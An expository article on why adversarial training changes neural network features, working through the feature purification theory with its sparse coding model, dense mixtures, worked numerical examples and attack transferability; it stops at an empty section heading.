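# Feature-Learning Theories of Why Adversarial Training Changes a Network's Representations

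## What does it mean for adversarial training to change a network's features?

Adversarial training trains a neural network to keep small, deliberately chosen changes to an input from changing its answer. An attack algorithm perturbs each training input to raise the network's current loss, and the network then trains on the perturbed inputs. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, still call it the most effective empirical defence. It also changes the network's internals. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, noticed that the weights of a handwritten-digit classifier trained this way had become "significantly more localized and interpretable". Feature-learning theories try to explain that change by how gradient descent builds a network's features.

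### Attacks and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input changed by a small perturbation, chosen so that the model misclassifies it. A norm measures the perturbation's size, and a radius $\varepsilon$ caps it. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, an attacker may change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$, while under the $\ell_2$ norm, the whole perturbation may have Euclidean length at most $\varepsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues fooled GoogLeNet, a classifier of photographs, with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

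Clean accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly without perturbation. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the radius. The two can differ greatly. A logistic regression that Goodfellow and colleagues trained to tell 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of clean digits, but 99% when each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to 0.25.

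Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its label and $L$ for the loss. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the inputs the attack produces. The fast gradient method approximates the inner problem with one step of length $\varepsilon$, the full allowed radius, in the direction that raises the loss fastest to first order. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm that step is $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$, and the method is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and projects the input back into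 the allowed ball after each one.

Neither procedure is sure to find the true maximum, because the loss of a deep network is not concave in the input. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient-based attackers will not find much higher losses, though a rare, isolated maximum could still exist. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their networks kept 89% accuracy on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and 46% on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

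### Hidden weights as features

Most of the theory concerns a network with one hidden layer:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle w_i,x\rangle-b_i),\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0).$$

The sign of $f(x)$ is the predicted class. Neuron $i$ depends on the input only through the inner product $\langle w_i,x\rangle$. Its output doesn't change when $x$ moves at right angles to $w_i$, but it rises when $x$ moves along $w_i$, once the inner product has passed the threshold $b_i$. So $w_i$ is the pattern that the neuron detects, and *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) uses "hidden weight" and "feature" as synonyms. Because $w_i$ has as many entries as the input, it can be drawn as an image when the network takes images as input, which is how Goodfellow's group noticed the change in their digit classifier. In deeper layers, a weight vector acts on the outputs of the layer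 below rather than on pixels, so it corresponds less directly to an input pattern.

To say that training has changed a feature, one needs a way to compare two weight vectors. Allen-Zhu and Li use the absolute cosine of the angle between them,

$$\theta(w,w')=\frac{|\langle w,w'\rangle|}{\|w\|_2\,\|w'\|_2},$$

which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. One also needs to know which neuron to compare with which. Two networks trained separately can compute nearly the same function with their neurons permuted or otherwise rearranged, and then a low cosine means nothing. Allen-Zhu and Li avoid the problem by starting adversarial training from a network that has already gone through clean training, so that neuron $i$ before and neuron $i$ after are the same unit. Practitioners more often start adversarial training from random weights, where the comparison is harder to make.

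### What happens in a linear classifier

Take away the hidden layer, and the effect of adversarial training has an exact formula. Let the classifier be the sign of $w\cdot x$ and the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, so that the margin $y(w\cdot x)$ is positive when the answer is right. The worst margin that an attacker can force is

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\, y\,w\cdot(x+\delta) &= y(w\cdot x)+\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\, y\,w\cdot\delta\\
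&= y(w\cdot x)-\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\, w\cdot\delta\\
&= y(w\cdot x)-\varepsilon\,\|w\|_*.
\end{aligned}$$

The second line holds because the ball is symmetric, and the last is the definition of the dual norm, $\|w\|_*=\max_{\|\delta\|\le 1} w\cdot\delta$. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks the dual norm is the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute weights; the $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual. This also explains why tiny changes to the input can change the output so much. If $n$ pixels have weights of average absolute value $s$, an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can shift the output by $\varepsilon s n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$.

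Since the loss $\ell$ falls as the margin rises, the adversarial loss is $\ell\big(y(w\cdot x)-\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)$. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves this for convex losses in general. The formula replaces the maximization over perturbations with a penalty on the size of $w$.

However, this penalty is inside the loss, whereas weight decay and similar norm penalties are added to it. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that once the model classifies a point with a wide margin, the logistic loss is nearly flat there, so the term $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ adds almost nothing to it. An added $\ell_1$ penalty doesn't fade as the margin grows. The researchers found a large difference in practice, in a nonlinear network. Adversarial training with $\varepsilon=0.25$ worked well on digits, whereas an $\ell_1$ penalty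 on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck at over 5% error on its training data. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but brought no benefit.

In linear regression, adversarial training can act much like an explicit penalty on the coefficients, but the two are not equivalent. The adversarial loss is $(|y-x\cdot\beta|+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*)^2$, where $\beta$ is the vector of coefficients and $\varepsilon$ is the radius of the perturbations. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients, Ribeiro and colleagues varied the radius of $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training and obtained almost the same sequence of solutions as the Lasso, which adds an $\ell_1$ penalty to the squared error. But when there are more coefficients than data points, adversarial training at any radius below a certain threshold returns the smallest-norm solution that fits the data perfectly.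 The Lasso and ridge regression (which uses a squared $\ell_2$ penalty instead) approach a perfect fit only as their penalty shrinks to zero.

A linear classifier has no features in the sense of the previous formulas, because it applies one set of weights directly to the input coordinates. Adversarial training adjusts those weights. As Allen-Zhu and Li point out, when a linear model is built on any fixed list of features, adversarial training likewise changes only the weights that combine them.

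### From adversarial loss to gradient penalty

For a nonlinear network no exact formula exists, but a first-order Taylor expansion in the input gives an approximate one. If $L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)$ throughout the ball, then the same maximisation as in the linear case gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\;\approx\; L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_*.$$

Adversarial training then amounts to clean training plus a gradient penalty. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) derives this equivalence for training on equal parts clean and attacked data, where the penalty has weight $\varepsilon/2$. With $\ell_2$ attacks, the penalty reproduces double backpropagation, a regulariser that Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991.

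In the two-layer network the gradient of the output with respect to the input is

$$\nabla_x f(x)=\sum_{i:\,\langle w_i,x\rangle>b_i} a_i\,w_i,$$

the weighted sum of the features of whichever neurons are active at $x$. A gradient penalty thus acts on features, but only on their sum. Two active neurons can carry large components that cancel each other, at no cost to the penalty. A perturbation that pushes one of the two below its threshold undoes the cancellation, and the first-order expansion does not register it.

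The expansion is exact only for infinitesimal perturbations. For a nonzero radius, it is accurate as long as the loss is close to linear across the whole ball, which in a ReLU network requires that few important neurons switch on or off inside it. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues concede that higher-order terms could dominate, though in their own experiments the first-order term accounted for most of the effect. Mądry and colleagues, however, found successful perturbations that pointed against the gradient at the original image, which could not happen if the loss were linear. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports a more extreme failure in networks trained on single-step FGSM attacks, which can suddenly lose their robustness to PGD. When this happened, a measure of how well input gradients at nearby points agree in direction fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass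 through the training data.

Multi-step adversarial training has the opposite effect. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) measures the gap between the true loss at a perturbed input and its first-order prediction, and finds that the loss surface becomes more linear as training uses more PGD steps. According to *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), adversarial training also lowers the curvature of the loss, the second-order term that a gradient penalty leaves out, and small gradients alone may give a false sense of robustness. So the first-order expansion tends to be accurate for networks that have already undergone strong adversarial training, which is weak support for replacing that training with a gradient penalty. Penalizing the gradient at the data points does not by itself make the loss linear throughout the perturbation ball around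 each point.

### Lazy training and feature learning

Expanding the network in its weights, rather than in its input, gives a different approximation:

$$f_{\mathrm{lin}}(x;\theta)=f(x;\theta_0)+\langle\theta-\theta_0,\;\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\rangle,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the random starting point. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, write it out for two layers. If only the hidden weights train, neuron $i$ moves from $w_i^{0}$ to $w_i^{0}+\Delta_i$, and the thresholds are zero, the formula becomes

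$$f_{\mathrm{lin}}(x)=f(x;\theta_0)+\sum_i a_i\,\mathbf{1}[\langle w_i^{0},x\rangle>0]\,\langle\Delta_i,x\rangle.$$

For a given input, the random initialization alone determines which neurons are on or off. The model is still nonlinear in the input but linear in its trainable parameters, so it is a linear model over random, fixed features.

Training is in the lazy regime when the real network stays close to this linearised one throughout. In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) consider a network of $m$ neurons whose output is scaled by $1/\sqrt m$. They define the lazy regime as every hidden weight vector staying within $C_0/\sqrt m$ of its starting value, for some constant $C_0$. The starting vectors have length about $\sqrt d$ for inputs of dimension $d$. With 784 pixels, 10,000 neurons and $C_0=1$, a vector of length about 28 moves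 by at most 0.01, so its direction barely changes. The network can still fit data because, on inputs of length 1, each neuron can shift the output by up to $C_0/m$, and $m$ such shifts can add up to a change of order one.

Wide networks are often lazy, but width alone does not make them so. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) attribute laziness to the scale of the model's output. If the output is zero at the start of training, multiplying it by a large factor means that the weights need to move only slightly to fit the labels, so the model stays close to its linearisation. A two-layer network of large width $m$ becomes lazy when its output is scaled by $1/\sqrt m$, but not when it is scaled by $1/m$. They also doubt that laziness explains the success of real networks, because standard convolutional networks for images performed worse when forced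 into the lazy regime.

In the feature-learning regime, also called the rich regime, the hidden weights move far enough to change direction. Allen-Zhu and Li say the cosine between a neuron's initial and trained weights might be as low as 0.2, for example. In their recent review, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) note that practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit, and that the balance of initialisation scale, learning rate and width determines which regime a very wide network enters.

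The neural tangent kernel (NTK), $K(x,x')=\langle\nabla_\theta f(x),\nabla_\theta f(x')\rangle$, describes the lazy regime in terms of data points instead of weights. A small gradient step on the training point $x'$ changes the output at $x$ in proportion to $K(x,x')$, so the kernel measures how similar the two inputs are for the purposes of training. The kernel generally changes as the weights change. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that under their scaling, as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, it converges to a function that does not depend on the random initial weights and stays constant during training. Apart from its random initial output, the network is then a kernel machine, meaning that its prediction is a weighted sum of fixed similarities to the training points.

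Adversarial training can therefore reweight a lazy network's random features but cannot alter them. Wang and colleagues prove that in their setting no such reweighting makes the network robust. Allen-Zhu and Li work in the feature-learning regime, where they attribute fragility to dense mixtures, which are small components of a neuron's weights spread over nearly all the data's underlying directions. On their account, adversarial training removes these components and keeps most of each feature. Yet the min-max objective has no explicit term for features. It reduces to a margin penalty in a linear model, and to a gradient penalty in any smooth model when the perturbation radius is small. Either penalty could be added to the loss without running an attack, which raises the question of whether adversarial training does something to the features that an explicit penalty would not.

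## Why does ordinary training leave fragile components in useful features?

In the feature purification theory, the gradient that builds a feature during clean training also adds a small component along a direction common to the whole task, and nothing in the clean data removes it. Allen-Zhu and Li published the argument at FOCS 2021, a theoretical computer science conference. They prove it for artificial data and a two-layer network, a setting simple enough to follow a neuron from its random start to the end of training. Adversarial training later removes the small component, but the theory mainly explains how it gets there.

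### Inputs made of a few directions

Allen-Zhu and Li draw their inputs from a sparse coding model, in which each input combines a few elements of a large dictionary of directions:

$$x = Mz+\xi .$$

The columns $M_1,\dots,M_d$ of $M$ are the dictionary. In the main setting, they are perpendicular unit vectors, and there are as many of them as the input has dimensions. The hidden vector $z$ lists how much of each direction the input contains, and $\xi$ is noise. For a photograph, one might picture $M_j$ as an edge at a particular place and angle, and $z_j$ as its contrast.

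The entries of $z$ are independent, and most are zero. Each is as likely to be positive as negative, and the nonzero ones have absolute values between $1/\sqrt k$ and 1. An entry's absolute value is about $1/\sqrt k$ with probability of order $k/d$ and reaches 1 with probability of order $1/d$. A typical input therefore has about $k$ active directions out of $d$ and a length of about 1. The number $k$ grows with $d$ but stays below $\sqrt d$.

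The label is

$$y=\mathrm{sign}(\langle w^*,z\rangle),$$

where $w^*$ is a fixed vector whose entries all have absolute values of order 1. Every active direction thus votes on the label, and no direction has much more weight than another. The votes mostly cancel: adding $k$ terms of size $1/\sqrt k$ with random signs gives a total of about 1 in absolute value.

Since the dictionary directions are perpendicular, $\langle w^*,z\rangle=\langle Mw^*,Mz\rangle$. So without noise, a linear classifier with the weight vector $Mw^*=\sum_j w^*_jM_j$ labels every input correctly. This vector sums all $d$ dictionary directions, each with the sign that favours the positive label. It is the average label direction, because averaging $yx$ over the data gives a vector that points the same way (exactly if all the entries of $w^*$ have the same absolute value, and roughly otherwise).

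The linear classifier performs poorly, though. Allen-Zhu and Li allow Gaussian noise with a total length of order 1, spread evenly over all $d$ directions. The classifier collects noise from all of them, although only $k$ carry information about the label, and the noise in its output can be as large as the signal. It is also extremely fragile. Its margin is about 1 and its weight vector has length about $\sqrt d$, so by the margin formula for linear models, an $\ell_2$ perturbation of length about $1/\sqrt d$ can flip the predicted label. When $d$ is a million, that is about a thousandth of the input's length.

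### Neurons that ignore small inputs

A network can avoid both problems if it listens only to the directions that are active. Allen-Zhu and Li use a symmetric version of the two-layer ReLU network:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle w_i,x\rangle-b_i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-\langle w_i,x\rangle-b_i)\big].$$

Neuron $i$ outputs zero when $|\langle w_i,x\rangle|$ is below the threshold $b_i$. Above the threshold, its output has the same sign as $\langle w_i,x\rangle$. The output weights are fixed at 1, and gradient descent trains only the hidden weights.

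Suppose that neuron $i$ has learned $w_i=w^*_jM_j$ for a single $j$. Its inner product with a noiseless input is $w^*_jz_j$, which is direction $j$'s contribution to the label. With $d$ equal to a million and $k$ to 145, an active entry has size at least 0.083, whereas the noise along any one direction is only about 0.001. A threshold anywhere between the two blocks the noise but passes the contribution. A network with one such neuron for each direction would add up the contributions of the active directions and receive almost nothing from the rest.

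Clean training comes close to this solution. To make the proof work, Allen-Zhu and Li set the thresholds by hand rather than by gradient descent, starting them just above the typical size of the random inner products and raising them as the weights grow. They also add a little random noise before each ReLU, which smooths the gradient.

### How a neuron wins a direction

At the start of training, each hidden weight vector has independent Gaussian entries with a small standard deviation $\sigma_0$. Its component along any given $M_j$ is then also Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma_0$. The largest of its components across $d$ directions is about $\sqrt{2\ln d}$ times as large as a typical one, which is a little over 5 times for a million directions. The neuron is still only very slightly aligned with that direction, since the whole vector has length of about $1000\,\sigma_0$ and the cosine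 between the two is only about 0.005.

The threshold makes this slight preference decisive. If only the component of neuron $i$ along $M_j$ exceeds the threshold, the neuron will usually fire when $z_j$ reaches $\pm1$, but usually not when some other entry is large instead. A neuron learns only from the inputs on which it fires, so it learns mostly about direction $j$.

The sign of a neuron's initial component along $M_j$ also matters, because the gradient on average pushes that component towards the sign of $w^*_j$. A component that starts with the right sign grows, while one with the wrong sign first shrinks. Allen-Zhu and Li connect this phase of training to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network trains well because some of its parts happen to start with favourable weights.

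The lottery also explains why the network needs somewhat more than $d$ neurons. Each neuron wins a given direction with probability roughly $1/d$. With $d^{1+c_0}$ neurons, for some small constant $c_0$, each direction has about $d^{c_0}$ winners on average, so when $d$ is large, every direction very likely has at least one. Once a neuron wins direction $j$, its component along $M_j$ grows from almost nothing to order 1. The threshold rises with it, and eventually the neuron fires almost only when direction $j$ is active.

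### How the mixture accumulates

By this point the neuron seems to have learned a perfectly good feature. The trouble lies in the rest of the gradient. Leaving out the smoothing noise and the weight decay, gradient descent on the logistic loss moves neuron $i$ in the direction

$$-\nabla_{w_i}L=\mathbb{E}\big[\,s(x)\;y\;\mathbf{1}[\,|\langle w_i,x\rangle|>b_i\,]\;x\,\big],\qquad s(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,y f(x)}} .$$

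The factor $s(x)$ is always positive. It is about one half early in training and approaches zero on inputs that the network classifies with a wide margin. The indicator is 1 when the neuron fires and 0 otherwise. So each time the neuron fires, the update adds a multiple of the entire input $x$, signed by its label, rather than just the part of the input that made the neuron fire.

The inner product of this update with $Mw^*$ contains the factor $y\langle Mw^*,x\rangle$, which equals $y\langle w^*,z\rangle$ if we ignore the input noise. Because $y$ is by definition the sign of $\langle w^*,z\rangle$, this factor equals $|\langle w^*,z\rangle|$, which cannot be negative. Every input on which the neuron fires therefore pushes its weights towards $Mw^*$, whatever the input's label.

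In principle, that push could come entirely from the neuron's own direction $M_j$. It doesn't, as one can see by looking at a single other direction $M_{j'}$. Whether the neuron fires depends on $z_j$, which is independent of $z_{j'}$. But the label does depend on $z_{j'}$, if only slightly. Call the votes of all the other directions together $R$, so that $y=\mathrm{sign}(w^*_{j'}z_{j'}+R)$. Direction $j'$ decides the label only when $|R|<|w^*_{j'}z_{j'}|$, which has a probability proportional to $|w^*_{j'}z_{j'}|$ when the vote is small. When $R$ is larger than that, $y$ has the sign of $R$, which is as often positive as negative, and the contributions cancel. What remains on average is

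$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,z_{j'}\,]\;\approx\;c\,w^*_{j'}\,\mathbb{E}[z_{j'}^2]\;\approx\;\frac{c\,w^*_{j'}}{d}$$

for some positive constant $c$. Its sign is always the sign of $w^*_{j'}$.

The neuron fires on about a fraction $k/d$ of the inputs, so its unwanted update along $M_{j'}$ is of order $(k/d)\cdot(1/d)$. Its own direction $M_j$ is active whenever it fires, so the update along $M_j$ is of order $1/d$. The ratio of the first update to the second is $k/d$. By the time the component along $M_j$ has grown to order 1, each of the other $d-1$ directions has a component of order $k/d$ with the sign of $w^*_{j'}$, and these small components together form the dense mixture.

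Clean training does not undo this. On a clean input, the mixture adds about $(k/d)\langle w^*,z\rangle$ to the neuron's inner product, which is tiny compared with the $1/\sqrt k$ or more from an active $z_j$. This amount has the same sign as the label, so the mixture very slightly raises the network's confidence in the right answer and lowers the clean loss. Later in training, $s(x)$ falls and all updates shrink together, which slows the mixture's growth but does not reverse it.

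In its plain-language account of the theory, Microsoft Research says that the mixture has a high correlation with the average of the inputs but a low correlation with any particular input. This description is exact if each input is multiplied by its label before averaging, since the plain average is zero in this data model. A single input has about $k$ active directions with mixed signs and is nearly perpendicular to a vector that contains all $d$ directions. Only the sum of many inputs, each multiplied by its label, correlates strongly with that vector.

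### The two theorems

Theorem 5.1 concerns the accuracy of the trained network. Its setting is the sparse coding model with $k$ in a suitable range below $\sqrt d$, slightly more than $d$ neurons, small random initial weights, a small learning rate, a weight-decay term in the loss, and a number of training examples polynomial in $d$. After an initial period of training, the following two statements hold with high probability. The network is accurate on clean data,

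$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{sign}(f(x))=y\big]\;\ge\;1-o(1),$$

and it is almost always wrong under attack,

$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{sign}(f(x+\delta))=y\big]\;\le\;o(1)\qquad\text{for}\qquad \delta=-\,\tau\,y\,\frac{Mw^*}{\|Mw^*\|_2}.$$

Here $o(1)$ is a quantity that goes to zero as $d$ grows, and $\tau$ is the $\ell_2$ length of the perturbation. The second statement holds once $\tau$ exceeds a threshold that shrinks as a power of $d$, while the length of the input stays near 1.

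An accuracy near zero is much worse than guessing, which would give one half. The result holds even with unlimited training examples, and Allen-Zhu and Li let training run for a number of steps larger than any polynomial in $d$. The network finds the right features and generalises almost perfectly but is still fragile, so overfitting cannot be the cause in this setting. According to Microsoft Research, one school of researchers instead blames adversarial examples on the complexity of deep networks, which supposedly fit the data in an overly complicated way.

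Theorem 5.2 describes the hidden weights. For each neuron $i$ there is a set $N_i$ of directions, whose size stays bounded as $d$ grows, such that

$$w_i=\sum_{j\in N_i}\alpha_{ij}M_j+\sum_{j\notin N_i}\beta_{ij}M_j .$$

The random initialisation determines $N_i$, and the set does not change during the later part of training. The coefficients $\alpha_{ij}$ have absolute values of order 1 and the $\beta_{ij}$ are at most of order $k/d$, in both cases up to small powers of $d$. At least a constant times $d$ of the neurons win exactly one direction. In those neurons, nearly all the $\beta_{ij}$ have the same sign as $w^*_j$ and a size close to $k/d$. If neuron $i$ has won direction $j$ and $w^*_j$ is positive, the formula simplifies to

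$$w_i\;\approx\;\Theta(1)\,M_j\;+\;\sum_{j'\ne j}\Theta\!\Big(\frac kd\Big)\,\mathrm{sign}(w^*_{j'})\,M_{j'},$$

where $\Theta(\cdot)$ means "of this order, up to constant factors".

Later research on adversarial training still starts from this decomposition. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) restates it as a large robust feature plus a small dense mixture, but mistakenly describes $k$ as the number of image categories. In the theory, $k$ is the number of directions active in a typical input, and there are only two classes. With the mistaken definition, the formula would imply that features get more fragile as a dataset gains classes, which does not follow from the theorems.

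### A worked example

The theorems leave their constants unspecified, so we use a numerical example to show the orders of magnitude. We set every constant to 1, give every entry of $w^*$ an absolute value of 1, and assume one neuron for each direction. With $d=1{,}000{,}000$ and $k=d^{0.36}\approx145$, an active entry of $z$ has size $1/\sqrt{145}\approx0.083$. We also assume the thresholds are high enough to keep the inactive neurons silent, and we ignore the thresholds' effect on the active ones. This example illustrates the scaling and is not a proven bound for these values.

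Each of the million small components in a neuron has size $k/d=0.000145$. Their combined length is $0.000145\times\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}=0.145$, while the main component has length 1. The cosine between the neuron's weights and its main component is therefore about 0.99, so by this measure the neuron is an almost pure feature.

On a clean input, $|\langle w^*,z\rangle|$ is about 1, and the mixture shifts the inner product of each active neuron by about 0.000145. There are about 145 active neurons, so the output shifts by

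$$145\times0.000145=\frac{k^2}{d}\approx0.02 .$$

The output itself is about 1, so the mixtures account for around 2% of it.

Now perturb the input by a vector of length 0.083 along $Mw^*$, against the label. The perturbation is as long as one active entry of $z$, and about 8% of the length of the input. It lines up perfectly with the mixture in every neuron, so each active neuron shifts by $0.145\times0.083\approx0.012$. That is only a seventh of the neuron's ordinary activation of 0.083. But the ordinary activations have mixed signs and largely cancel, leaving a total of about 1, whereas these shifts all have the same sign and add up:

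$$145\times0.012=\frac{k^2}{\sqrt d}\times0.083\approx1.7 .$$

When the output's typical size is 1, a shift of 1.7 against it changes the answer for most inputs. If the sum of the votes is roughly normally distributed, the answer would flip for about nine in ten inputs.

The main components of the features contribute almost none of this shift. The perturbation moves the input by only 0.000083 along any single dictionary direction, so the main components of all 145 active neurons together shift the output by about 0.012. That is less than a hundredth of what the mixtures contribute.

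The attack is this effective only because every neuron picked up the same direction, and the gradient formula explains why they all did. If the small components had signs that varied randomly from neuron to neuron, the mixtures of the 145 active neurons would partly cancel when added together. Even the best perturbation of the same length could then use them to shift the output by only about 0.14.

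The example also depends on the choice of $k$. With $d$ still at one million, and a perturbation as long as one active entry, the shifts would be:

| Active directions, $k$ | Length of perturbation, $1/\sqrt k$ | Shift on a clean input, $k^2/d$ | Shift under attack, $k^{3/2}/\sqrt d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.141 | 0.0025 | 0.35 |
| 145 | 0.083 | 0.021 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 0.045 | 0.25 | 11 |

With 50 active directions, the mixtures are too weak for an attack of this length to flip most answers, while with 500 the attack is highly effective but the mixtures already noticeably change the results on clean inputs. The effect is both strong and hidden when $k$ is between about $d^{1/3}$ and $d^{1/2}$, or 100 and 1,000 here. The example uses $k = 145$, near the lower end, and a perturbation of length 0.048 would shift its output by 1. That length is almost fifty times the 0.001 that defeats the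 linear classifier, so clean training does give the network some robustness that a linear model lacks, but much less than its features could support without the mixtures.

### Why the same attack works on other networks

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input altered to fool one network also fools a separately trained one. Mądry and colleagues observed this between networks with independent random initialisations. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) estimates that adversarial perturbations span a space of about 25 dimensions, and that two different models share a significant fraction of it.

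The feature purification theory explains why one perturbation can damage separately trained networks. If two networks start from different random weights, the neuron that detects an edge in one may detect something unrelated in the other. But $Mw^*$ depends only on the dictionary and the labelling rule, so both networks accumulate the same mixture, and a perturbation along it damages both. The formula for $\delta$ in Theorem 5.1 therefore does not involve the network. An attacker could find the approximate direction without access to any model by averaging $yx$ over enough labelled data.

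That formula also depends on the input only through its label, so the theory predicts that one perturbation should fool a network on nearly all inputs of a class. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) cites earlier experiments with a similar result, in which the perturbation found for one input often worked on many others.

Other explanations also predict transfer, so it is not strong evidence for dense mixtures. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* shows that certain two-layer ReLU networks have adversarial directions that transfer to all other networks of the same kind, and to all the training data of a given class. These directions also transfer to linear classifiers, but a linear classifier's adversarial directions need not transfer to the networks. In the sparse coding model they do transfer if the perturbation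 is large enough, because the noiseless linear classifier and the mixtures share the direction $Mw^*$.

Tramèr and colleagues also found that the decision boundaries of different models lie close together in arbitrary directions, including harmless ones. This suggests that separately trained models are quite similar in general, beyond sharing one fragile direction. A single direction also cannot span a 25-dimensional space, but the theory covers only two classes, and a task with more classes might well produce several label directions.

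Mądry and colleagues' experiments on adversarially trained networks fit the theory better. Attacks transferred less well between two networks trained on PGD examples than between two clean-trained ones, and the gradients of different architectures became much less correlated. We would expect both results if adversarial training removes a component that clean-trained networks share. But transfer also fell as the PGD-trained networks became wider, which the mixture argument doesn't obviously explain.

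### What the result depends on

Ordinary training leaves these fragile components in place mainly because inputs are sparse. Each input activates few directions, so it barely overlaps with the mixture, and the mixture has little effect on clean data. If $k$ rose to $\sqrt d$, the clean shift $k^2/d$ would reach order 1, and the mixtures would noticeably affect the clean loss.

The mixture is dense because the coordinates are independent. In the gradient calculation, each foreign direction gets the same small update because its presence is unrelated to whether the neuron fires. In real images, features are often correlated, since edges that belong to one object tend to appear together. If direction $j'$ were active every time direction $j$ was, the update along $M_{j'}$ would be larger by a factor of about $d/k$, and the neuron would learn both directions at similar strength. The result would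 be a merged feature, without small amounts of noise spread over a million directions. Microsoft Research also acknowledges that the findings are very provisional and that natural images have much richer structure than sparsity. The fragile components in real networks might therefore have some structure other than a dense mixture.

The same account includes some evidence from images, where adversarial perturbations of clean-trained networks look dense, like random noise, as the theory predicts. This is only a loose test, because any theory in which the fragile directions don't resemble objects would predict much the same perturbations.

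The thresholds make each neuron selective. The factor $k/d$ in the size of the mixture is the share of inputs on which a neuron fires, and a neuron that fired on half of all inputs would pick up a far larger mixture. Allen-Zhu and Li guarantee this selectivity by raising the thresholds on a schedule. In an ordinary network, gradient descent trains the biases that set the thresholds, along with the other parameters, and the theorem does not establish that this would make the neurons equally selective.

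Fixing the output weights at 1 looks less important. If a neuron had an output weight of $-1$, the gradient would push its hidden weights towards $-Mw^*$, and the output weight would reverse the sign again, so the neuron's mixture would still add to the others. Training the output weights along with the features is harder to analyse. If a neuron's output weight changed sign partway through training, its mixture would work against the others until further training replaced it, and the proof does not cover such cases.

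## How does adversarial training remove those components?

Adversarial training removes dense mixtures because attacked inputs overlap with them strongly, while clean inputs hardly do. On a clean input, the gradient nudges each firing neuron towards the average label direction $Mw^*$. On an attacked input, the same formula gives a much stronger push in the opposite direction. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, in the sparse coding model, this training makes a network robust while barely changing its weights. Their experiments on photographs are consistent with this result but could have other explanations.

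### How an attack reverses the push

During clean training, every firing adds a positive multiple of $yx$ to a neuron's weights. Adversarial training puts $x+\delta$ in place of $x$. Suppose the attack moves the input a distance $\tau$ along $Mw^*$, against the label. Leaving out the input noise, the push along $Mw^*$ is then proportional to

$$y\langle Mw^*,\,x+\delta\rangle=|\langle w^*,z\rangle|-\tau\,\|Mw^*\|_2\;\approx\;1-\tau\sqrt d .$$

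In the earlier example, where 145 of the million directions are active, a perturbation of length 0.001 cancels the push, and a longer one reverses it.

The fast gradient method moves the input against the gradient of the output, which is the sum of the active neurons' weight vectors. The main components of those 145 vectors are perpendicular, so their sum has length $\sqrt{145}\approx12$, while the mixtures are all parallel to $Mw^*$, so their sum has length $145\times0.145\approx21$. The attack therefore points mostly along $Mw^*$. A perturbation of length 0.083 moves the input by about 0.072 along $Mw^*$, whereas the clean input has a component of only about 0.001 in the opposite direction, so the push away from $Mw^*$ is about seventy times as strong as the push towards it.

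The main component of each neuron also shrinks a little, because the attack weakens each active entry by about 0.0035. That push is small compared with the component's length of 1, and the clean part of the input counteracts it. The mixture shrinks far sooner because its length is only 0.145 and the push on it is twenty times as large.

As the mixture shrinks, the gradient of the output turns away from $Mw^*$, and so does the attack. For a perturbation of length 0.048, the pushes towards and away from $Mw^*$ balance when less than 1% of the original mixture is left. All of this is rough arithmetic with every constant set to 1, and the actual proof uses a different argument.

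### The theorem for $\ell_2$ attacks

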